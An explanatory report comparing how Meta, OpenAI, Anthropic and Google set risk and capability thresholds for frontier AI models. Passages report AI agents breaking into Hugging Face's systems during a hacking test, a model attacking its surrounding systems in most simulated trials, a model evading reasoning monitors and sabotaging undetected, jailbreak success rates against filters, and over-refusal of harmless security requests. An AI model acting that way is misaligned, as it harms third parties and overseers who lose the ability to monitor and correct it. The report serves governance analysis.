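The high rating required Meta to show that its safeguards worked. In one test, an automated attacker rewrote 254 requests for help with serious cyberattacks, altering both the user's message and the developer's instructions. Testers counted an attack as successful if any of three answers broke Meta's policy. With every filter running, 3.9% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 6.9% on a public test, Poly-Guard Bench, in conversations of up to ten turns.

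Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model. It didn't explain why these rates were low enough. A patient attacker can send far more than three requests, and Meta acknowledges that the industry still hasn't solved the problem of jailbreaks that adapt to a model's defences. It relies partly on monitoring to catch people who keep trying, but keeps the details private so that attackers can't use them. The safeguards also hinder honest users, with Muse Spark 1.1 refusing 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

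### The evidence on chemical and biological weapons

Meta's first high rating for a model under version 2 was for chemical and biological risk. The original Muse Spark report gives that rating to the model without safeguards. The model scored 88.4% on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge with dangerous uses. Experts had scored about 60% on a subset of the questions. The model scored lower on practical troubleshooting, with 54.4% in molecular biology and 49.7% in virology.

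Testers also examined "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that might stop a real attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on the chemical bottlenecks, 50.0% on the biological ones and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. The best of three unnamed open-source models scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0% on the same tests. If that model is freely available, an attacker might gain little from Muse Spark, at least on the biological steps.

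Whether a rival's equally dangerous model should affect the rating depends on the baseline, and Meta uses more than one. Under its "net new" criterion, the comparison is with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so the rival's model doesn't lower the rating. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Against that baseline, the same model could appear to add almost nothing. The high rating for Muse Spark fits the "net new" criterion, which is stricter.

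In July, Meta kept the high rating for Muse Spark 1.1 under two of its three weapons outcomes, those for known or equivalent weapons. It did not extend the rating to the third, biological weapons with new capabilities. Separate ratings are more useful to an outsider than a single rating for "biology" because they indicate which attackers Meta is worried about and what those attackers might gain.

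The framework is unusually concrete about safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon, Meta expects a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the requests in English and 96.8% under attack. In Meta's tests, GPT-5.5 refused only 69.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.7%, so the 80% threshold is not trivial to meet. The 40% threshold is much harder to defend as evidence of moderate risk, because a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the requests under attack.

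Meta has reached the same finding twice more. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. In October, the company launched what Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out this risk for those models, but rated it moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Meta put the models on sale with a shorter model card and promised a full safety report later.

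### What the outcome layer adds

Meta gives two reasons for starting from outcomes. The first is that models' capabilities change faster than the catastrophes worth preventing, so a framework based on outcomes should last longer. The second is that a company that starts with the worst events will spend its effort on the worst risks.

Cyber 2 shows how the first argument could work. It refers to "current popular software", so if the makers of browsers and operating systems repaired most of their serious flaws, Meta could lower a model's rating without rewriting the outcome. A threshold based on a fixed hacking skill would need revising, because an advanced cyber capability today may later become common defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

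Still, the outcomes have been less stable than the argument suggests. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the original version of Cyber 2, which covered only software that followed best security practice. Fourteen months later, Meta had removed that condition and added the casualties and financial losses. Meta accepts that it may add, remove or revise outcomes as it learns more. The baseline in the cyber scenarios will also become harder to use as more attackers and defenders depend on AI, because it will be harder to estimate what an attack would have cost without it.

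Meta's treatment of nuclear weapons is better evidence for the second argument. Many frameworks group them with chemical and biological weapons. Meta asked what stops people from building one and decided that the main obstacle was access to nuclear material, which a language model cannot supply. It put nuclear risk on a list for further study and concentrated its testing elsewhere. A company that started from dangerous knowledge would have less reason to treat nuclear weapons differently. Meta's approach saves effort, but if its judgement about the main obstacle were wrong, a serious danger would go untested.

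Meta's tests measure capabilities. The July report describes the high threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities", although the Frontier Model Forum classifies Meta's cyber thresholds as outcomes. Other developers run several of the same tests, so it would be hard to tell from the scores alone whether a developer's framework is based on outcomes or capabilities.

The outcomes do affect how Meta interprets the scores. Meta rates a model for a particular kind of release, because an attacker's options depend on how the model is released. Someone using a chat service can only try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts, while someone who downloads the model can retrain it, so before an open release Meta tests how dangerous the model becomes with further training. The same set of skills can therefore lead to different ratings, which makes much more sense if the aim is to prevent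 an event than if the skill itself is the limit.

The framework is weakest in connecting a test score to a real attack. Meta has to decide whether 59% on CyberGym makes a model a "material factor" in a catastrophe, and neither the outcome nor the scenario determines the answer. Meta could test the Cyber 2 scenario more directly with an uplift trial, which the framework already allows for. The trial would measure how much time the model saves experts in finding and exploiting serious flaws. It still would not show how much damage an attack would do, but it would account for the month of expert work that the current test leaves out.

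## The case for capability thresholds

Each time Meta rates a model, it has to judge from the test scores whether the model makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do most of that reasoning once, when they write their thresholds. They work out which abilities would make severe harm possible and commit to precautions for any model that has them. Testers then mainly have to establish what each model can do.

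Capability thresholds let a developer act before anyone is hurt. The developer can test a model for a dangerous ability and decide in advance which precautions each result requires. It also controls the model, so it can secure the files, retrain the model or refuse to sell it, whereas it can do little to protect the hospitals and power grids that an attacker might target. Forbidding an outcome without attaching any tests offers none of these advantages. By the time anyone can observe an AI-assisted epidemic, people are already ill, and if the model's files are public, nobody can recall them.

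### If-then commitments

A rule of this kind is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place before going further. The idea entered company policy through METR, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it in their first frameworks in late 2023, and the version list in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts in May 2024.

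According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote its framework well before any model approached the abilities it covers, so that it could plan its response. An early promise is easier to make because no product launch depends on it yet. It also lets people agree on a rule even if they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AI will never help design a pandemic virus loses little by promising precautions in case it does.

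Both halves of the promise need to be precise, and Anthropic has found precision hard to maintain. In October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new risks. It also no longer lists specific controls for future models, and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

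### How much warning a test gives

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a warning can come in time. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it then released on September 3. During those four weeks it tightened security and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If the only rule had been a ban on catastrophic cyberattacks, OpenAI could have released Astra in early August without breaking it.

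Still, four weeks is not long. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set out detailed safeguards only for High models, and the company expected to update it before any of its models became Critical. The update didn't come in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was rewriting the framework when its models were already approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Its engineers therefore had to work out how to protect a Critical model while building one.

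The tests can also cause harm. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests Meta uses, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. Testers have good reason to do this, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. But with the safeguards off, testers can find a danger before anyone is hurt only if they isolate the test properly.

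Developers have tried to build in a margin for error. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer so that tests would flag a model well before further scaling took it to a threshold. The company dropped the number in 2024 because the science was too immature to support it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Google now sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. It has also treated models as being over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is safer than wrongly clearing a dangerous model but may burden a harmless one with safeguards.

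### The thresholds in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 17. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, but the company applied the same wording to Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI sets two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new way with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google distinguishes "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm, from lower "tracked" levels, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. It gives no figures for either. Anthropic has four thresholds and doesn't rank them.

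| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (for Google, also nuclear and radiological) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. Separately, replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | High: give novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people | Tracked: help actors with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: help them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
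| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | High: have the effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: automate research fully, or sustain progress at five times the 2024 pace | Critical: speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Higher still: replace any team at Google that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |
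| AI working against human control | Have enough access, trust and skill that its sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | Under study, no threshold | Tracked: have enough stealth and awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical, exploratory: change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

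### Anthropic on automated research

Anthropic's research threshold has the most explicit numbers. A model can cross it in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is for AI progress to reach twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

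Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Gains in AI multiply, so the yearly gain is squared. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and their algorithms become three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale

year at double pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second route doesn't apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress suggests it hasn't begun. But AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold if something else, such as a shortage of chips, was holding progress back. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

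For models at this level, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and to log all critical development work. It would use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. Since February 2026, some of the policy's strictest commitments have depended on what competitors do, so crossing the threshold doesn't automatically require a pause.

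### OpenAI on critical cyber capabilities

OpenAI has applied its Critical cyber threshold to a model, Astra, from the first suspicion that it might meet the threshold through to its release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

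Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them so that opening one file let an attacker run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI's definition requires this kind of success in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. OpenAI therefore had to judge that success against a few difficult targets would carry over to many others. This is a smaller inference than Meta has to make, because OpenAI didn't need to estimate how much damage the attacks would cause.

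Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The pause in August was only partial, and the company set the standard itself.

Before release, OpenAI tested the new safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

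A more capable model can also weaken the safeguards that its threshold requires. OpenAI's monitors read its models' written reasoning, and *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall, but the company is still investigating the problem.

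OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or their designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its advice. The board can reverse the leaders' decision.

### Google on weapons of mass destruction

A model reaches Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low or medium resources enough help, or "uplift", to add "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack killing 10,000 people would add 10 expected deaths. Because the threshold depends on expected harm, it is partly a risk threshold, but Google doesn't publish how much added harm is too much.

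Google tests for this level with "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios. Testers try to give the model the software and computing power that people are likely to use with it. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

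At the critical level, Google recommends protecting the model's files against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It also adds safeguards for users and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model at the tracked level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case. In both cases the "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify, must accept the remaining risk before a general release.

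Separate thresholds let Google match the precaution to the danger. It recommends the same file security for cyber capabilities as for weapons, arguing that automated defences make stricter measures unlikely to be worthwhile. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security, but only if the whole industry adopts it.

### The harm inside the threshold

Most of these thresholds already include an outcome in their definition. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

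OpenAI's method is even closer to Meta's. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. Four of them closely match Meta's, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. The fifth, that testers can measure the capability, resembles Meta's requirement for a scenario they can simulate. The two companies also treat nuclear weapons alike. OpenAI has no nuclear threshold and keeps the subject under study, partly because fissile material is hard to obtain. A company can evidently reach that conclusion without organising its framework around outcomes.

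However, the amount of harm a framework aims to prevent can have little effect on where it sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the top cyber tier in the legal document has the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. The same capabilities may be enough to cause either level of harm, but the figures clearly did little to determine where OpenAI set the threshold.

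The thresholds for automated research are the main exception, because they refer to the pace or cost of research rather than an injury. Anthropic worries that faster research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, and OpenAI worries that its oversight could not keep up. It would be difficult to cover this with a list of forbidden outcomes, since no single event marks the moment when a company loses its ability to prepare, but a capability threshold at least gives the developer something to look for.

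Meta differs most clearly from the other three companies in that it tries to keep the outcome fixed and expects to revise its view of which abilities could lead to it. The other three make the ability the limit, so they have to rewrite the threshold when they change their minds about the danger. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for new weapons to match the threat it had in mind more closely. In 2024, it had downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, after deciding that the original level did not require stronger safeguards.

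Frequent changes to a capability's definition weaken the claim that the capability is a fixed point. But while a definition stands, it limits what a company has to argue about. OpenAI judged Astra against a definition it had written 16 months earlier, and did not have to consider whether the world's defences had since improved enough to make the model safe.

### Medicine, defence and dual use

The main objection to capability thresholds is that the same skill can serve good and bad ends. A model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. On this view, limiting the skill itself would force developers to hold back their most useful models, and the problem would get worse as models improve.

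Supporters of thresholds reply that a threshold triggers safeguards and does not ban the skill. OpenAI stated in its 2025 revision that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. OpenAI released Astra to the public but initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

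A model can cross even a Critical threshold and still go on sale with safeguards, as Astra did. But Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged these safeguards would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to repair their systems. They can also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops.

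The reply works less well for developers who want to publish a model's files. Anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the safeguards, so a threshold that requires effective safeguards can amount to a ban on open release. Google keeps the option to publish anyway if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Some safeguards also reduce what the model can do. OpenAI's options include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a model "unlearn" specific knowledge. A vaccine researcher who needed that knowledge could not get it from the model, even after proving that they were trustworthy.

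## Deriving capability limits from forbidden outcomes

A developer can set a capability threshold so low that it holds back a useful model for little gain in safety, or so high that it fails to prevent a catastrophe. To judge whether a threshold is too low or too high, the developer has to know how much risk is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that a regulator or developer first choose the outcome to prevent and the highest probability of it they will tolerate. They would then use that limit to derive the capability threshold, which is the point at which the risk would exceed the limit.

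OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars and sets capability thresholds, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI doesn't explicitly link the thresholds to that definition. The same evaluation gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance.

A risk model connects a forbidden outcome to a capability limit by mapping the paths from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. With this map and a risk threshold, a developer can look for the capability level at which the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. The developer can draw on near misses, smaller incidents and trends in model performance. US nuclear regulators already take this approach, using overall safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

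Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm people care about. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, so it doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting another that is just as likely to kill people. A company that has written down its limit also can't so easily decide later that whatever risk it has taken was acceptable.

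The risk is still hard to estimate, partly because companies understand their models while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not to determine them, and that they rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability was valuable enough. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it means that no one is yet bound by the prohibition on the outcome.

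### The form of a risk threshold

A risk threshold has three parts: a size of harm S, a period T and a tolerated probability p.

P(harm of at least S within T) ≤ p

If S is a billion dollars, T is a year and p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe costing at least a billion dollars in any year must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The same limit covers anything worse, so regulators often add stricter limits for larger disasters. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

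A probability limit means little unless it states the period it covers. American aviation rules allow a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business calendar, but a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and the harm would then fall outside those 12 months.

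A limit that covers only some of the dangers has to be tighter than one that covers them all. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards at a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these separate limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, an AI developer that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe overall can't allow a 1 in 1,000 chance from cyberattacks and another 1 in 1,000 from biological weapons.

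Cyberattacks happen without AI, so it makes more sense to limit how much a model adds to the risk. That increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The increase also depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with a world that already contains its rivals' models, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to theirs.

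Risk tolerances in other industries vary too widely to be of much help in choosing p. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 groups worldwide could attempt a billion-dollar cyberattack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding each year. A regulator decides that a new model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. Adding probabilities this small is accurate enough.

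risk without the model: 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 a year

added risk allowed for each group: 0.001 ÷ 200 = 0.000005

Each group's chance may therefore rise by at most 5 in a million, from 10 to 15 in a million. The highest acceptable uplift factor, a group's chance with the model divided by its chance without it, is 1.5.

Now suppose the developer has safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk. Before safeguards, the model could add ten times as much, or 50 in a million for each group. The group's chance would rise from 10 to 60 in a million, a factor of 6. The general formula is

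highest factor = 1 + a ÷ (n × b × (1 − s))

where a is the added risk allowed, n the number of groups, b each group's chance without the model, and s the share of the added risk that safeguards remove.

| Case | Groups | Each group's yearly chance without the model | Added risk removed by safeguards | Highest uplift factor before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10 in a million | None | 1.5 |
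| Strong safeguards | 200 | 10 in a million | 90% | 6 |
| Slightly weaker safeguards | 200 | 10 in a million | 80% | 3.5 |
| More groups | 2,000 | 10 in a million | None | 1.05 |
| Less capable groups | 200 | 1 in a million | None | 6 |

The tolerated risk is the same in every row, yet the capability limit ranges from almost no uplift to a sixfold increase. Nobody has measured the numbers that cause this variation. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many groups there are, but an AI company probably doesn't. Each group's chance of success is even harder to establish, because at the rate in the first row, such an attack would happen once every 500 years on average.

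Safeguards are easier to test, but the usual tests don't measure how much risk they remove. For example, the share of attacks that got past Meta's filters isn't the share of the risk that remains. Small errors in estimating the risk removed matter. If a developer released a model with an uplift factor of 6, believing its safeguards removed 90% of the added risk when they removed only 80%, it would be adding twice the risk the regulator allowed.

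The example also assumes that the model creates no new attackers. If it made another 100 groups as capable as the first 200, they would use up the whole allowance even if the model gave the original groups no help. A limit on how much a model helps experts might not prevent this.

The developer then has to turn the factor into a test. Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed. A model that raises the chance of success at each step by about 11% makes the whole attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If half of all attempts at a step normally succeed, testers would have to detect a rise from 50% to about 55%. By the usual statistical standards, that would take a trial with more than a thousand people in each group.

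### A published derivation for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted a derivation of this kind with real data where they could find them. For each type of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states, they calculated

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtracted the harm that would occur without AI and added up the differences. They then adjusted the total for how widely available the model would be. Public access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and a model anyone can download may count as more.

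They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For evidence of capability, they used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model from before 2026 had completed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to such a model to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Full public access would therefore add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The precise figures deserve little weight, because the authors chose the mix of attackers, the success rates and the effect of restricting access. They are more confident that the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year, which holds even at the low end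 of their range for the cost of cybercrime.

Under this method, a forbidden outcome limits who can use a model as well as how capable it can be. The same model might be too dangerous to offer to everyone but acceptable for a few vetted customers, so a capability threshold alone is incomplete.

Expected harm is a poor match for a forbidden catastrophe, though. The billion-dollar figure comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total losses. A thousand frauds of a million dollars each would reach their benchmark without any catastrophe, and a limit of $1 billion in expected harm would allow a billion-dollar attack every year. The regulator in the worked example accepts an added chance of 1 in 1,000, which for a billion-dollar attack is only $1 million of expected harm.

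Anterola and colleagues set their lowest capability threshold without using the harm estimate. They propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all with a fixed amount of computation, and they say this rule would stand even if their dollar figures changed. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, a single successful run meets this requirement.

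For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated AI research, they don't estimate harm and look instead for a jump in the pace of progress, much as Anthropic does. Cyberattacks suit the full derivation best because there are so many to count. Even there, the harm estimate supports the threshold without determining what it should be.

### Safety cases that start with unacceptable outcomes

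A safety case can connect an outcome to a capability even when nobody can calculate the whole chain. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It first describes the systems and where they will run. It then specifies the unacceptable outcomes, which turns a vague promise to avoid catastrophe into claims that someone can examine, such as "AI system weights won't leave the server". (The weights are the files that contain the trained model.)

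Next, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who retrain the model will obey the terms of service. It divides the arrangement into parts, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors it, and argues that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally, it considers what could go wrong when the parts interact.

In one of their illustrations, the forbidden outcome is that terrorists use AI to develop a biological weapon, and the strategy is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions. As a safe substitute for that task, testers ask the model questions about developing such weapons and check whether it answers more than half correctly. The 50% mark is a capability threshold, but the developer can explain which outcome it is meant to help prevent and how.

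A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the testers have thought of strategies as good as the attackers', further training would have brought out any hidden ability, and the model won't acquire the ability later. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some routes, so they want the model to fall well short of the dangerous level.

This argument from inability stops working as models improve, and developers have to replace it. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby (inability), is in jail (control by safeguards), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). The fourth option is to trust a security company's word that the diamond is safe, as people may one day trust an AI adviser to judge other AI systems. Meta has already had to switch from an inability argument to a control argument for Muse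 Spark, which it rated high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

A simple rule can be based on a short safety case. Anthropic's first policy required better security for models that could survive and copy themselves on the internet. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind this rule, which is that the systems are probably safe if they can't copy themselves, or if their files are secure and the developer monitors them well. They recommend stating openly how a rule follows from its safety case. Had Anthropic done so, readers could have seen which step of the argument it had changed its mind about when it later downgraded this threshold.

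Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the chance of catastrophe during a deployment is below an agreed limit, for example 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. Developers can assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. But a safety case can omit a danger, and its assessors may not notice. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, an official review proposed "risk cases" that would focus on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a risk case for each AI safety case, so that a regulator hears both sides.

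### Anthropic's "strong argument" standard

Anthropic now uses arguments of this kind where it once listed controls. For each of its capability thresholds, its policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" about an outcome.

For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. For new weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced groups. For AI systems that might work against human control, the developer should show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Once AI can automate research, the developer must also account for malicious insiders at any level, including its chief executive.

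So the developer must make an argument once a model has a certain capability, and the outcome determines what that argument must prove. This is close to the chain Koessler and colleagues describe, but Anthropic doesn't give a tolerated probability. In the worked example, "significantly more likely" could mean a factor of 1.05 or a factor of 6, and two honest developers could disagree about which.

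Anthropic prefers arguments because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It acknowledges that under this approach one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. It doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone, but if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

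Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

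A critic can attack any one of these claims, which is an advantage over a single verdict that a model is safe, but the claims are hard to combine. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, while another takes them to mean 5% and 60%. The first would put the chance that such misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail against it at 0.3%, and the second at 2%. Anthropic's other claims might lower both figures, but the two estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly seven.

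### What risk modellers say is missing

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine the gap between thresholds and measured risk. They found that AI thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" refers to the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. Capability tests can't provide a number to replace it, because they don't measure how likely or severe the harm is.

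Researchers are trying two main ways to fill the gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scenario method that Anterola and colleagues drew on. Experts estimate how much a given benchmark score would change the frequency, success rate or damage of an attack. Events can prove these numerical predictions wrong, which is much harder with a word like "significantly". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each factor depends on the others. They can include the strength of a target's defences, but in their standard form they can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

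With both methods, modellers can usually study only a few scenarios, so many estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it is a dangerous basis for a threshold. If a model could contribute to a billion-dollar attack by three equally likely routes and the modellers had thought of one, the true added risk would be about three times their estimate.

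Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at avoiding detection too. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of attackers can manage each one. If the two skills are unrelated, a quarter of attackers will complete both, but if the same people have both skills, half will. Modelling all these connections soon becomes unmanageable, since five inputs have 10 possible pairings and ten inputs have 45.

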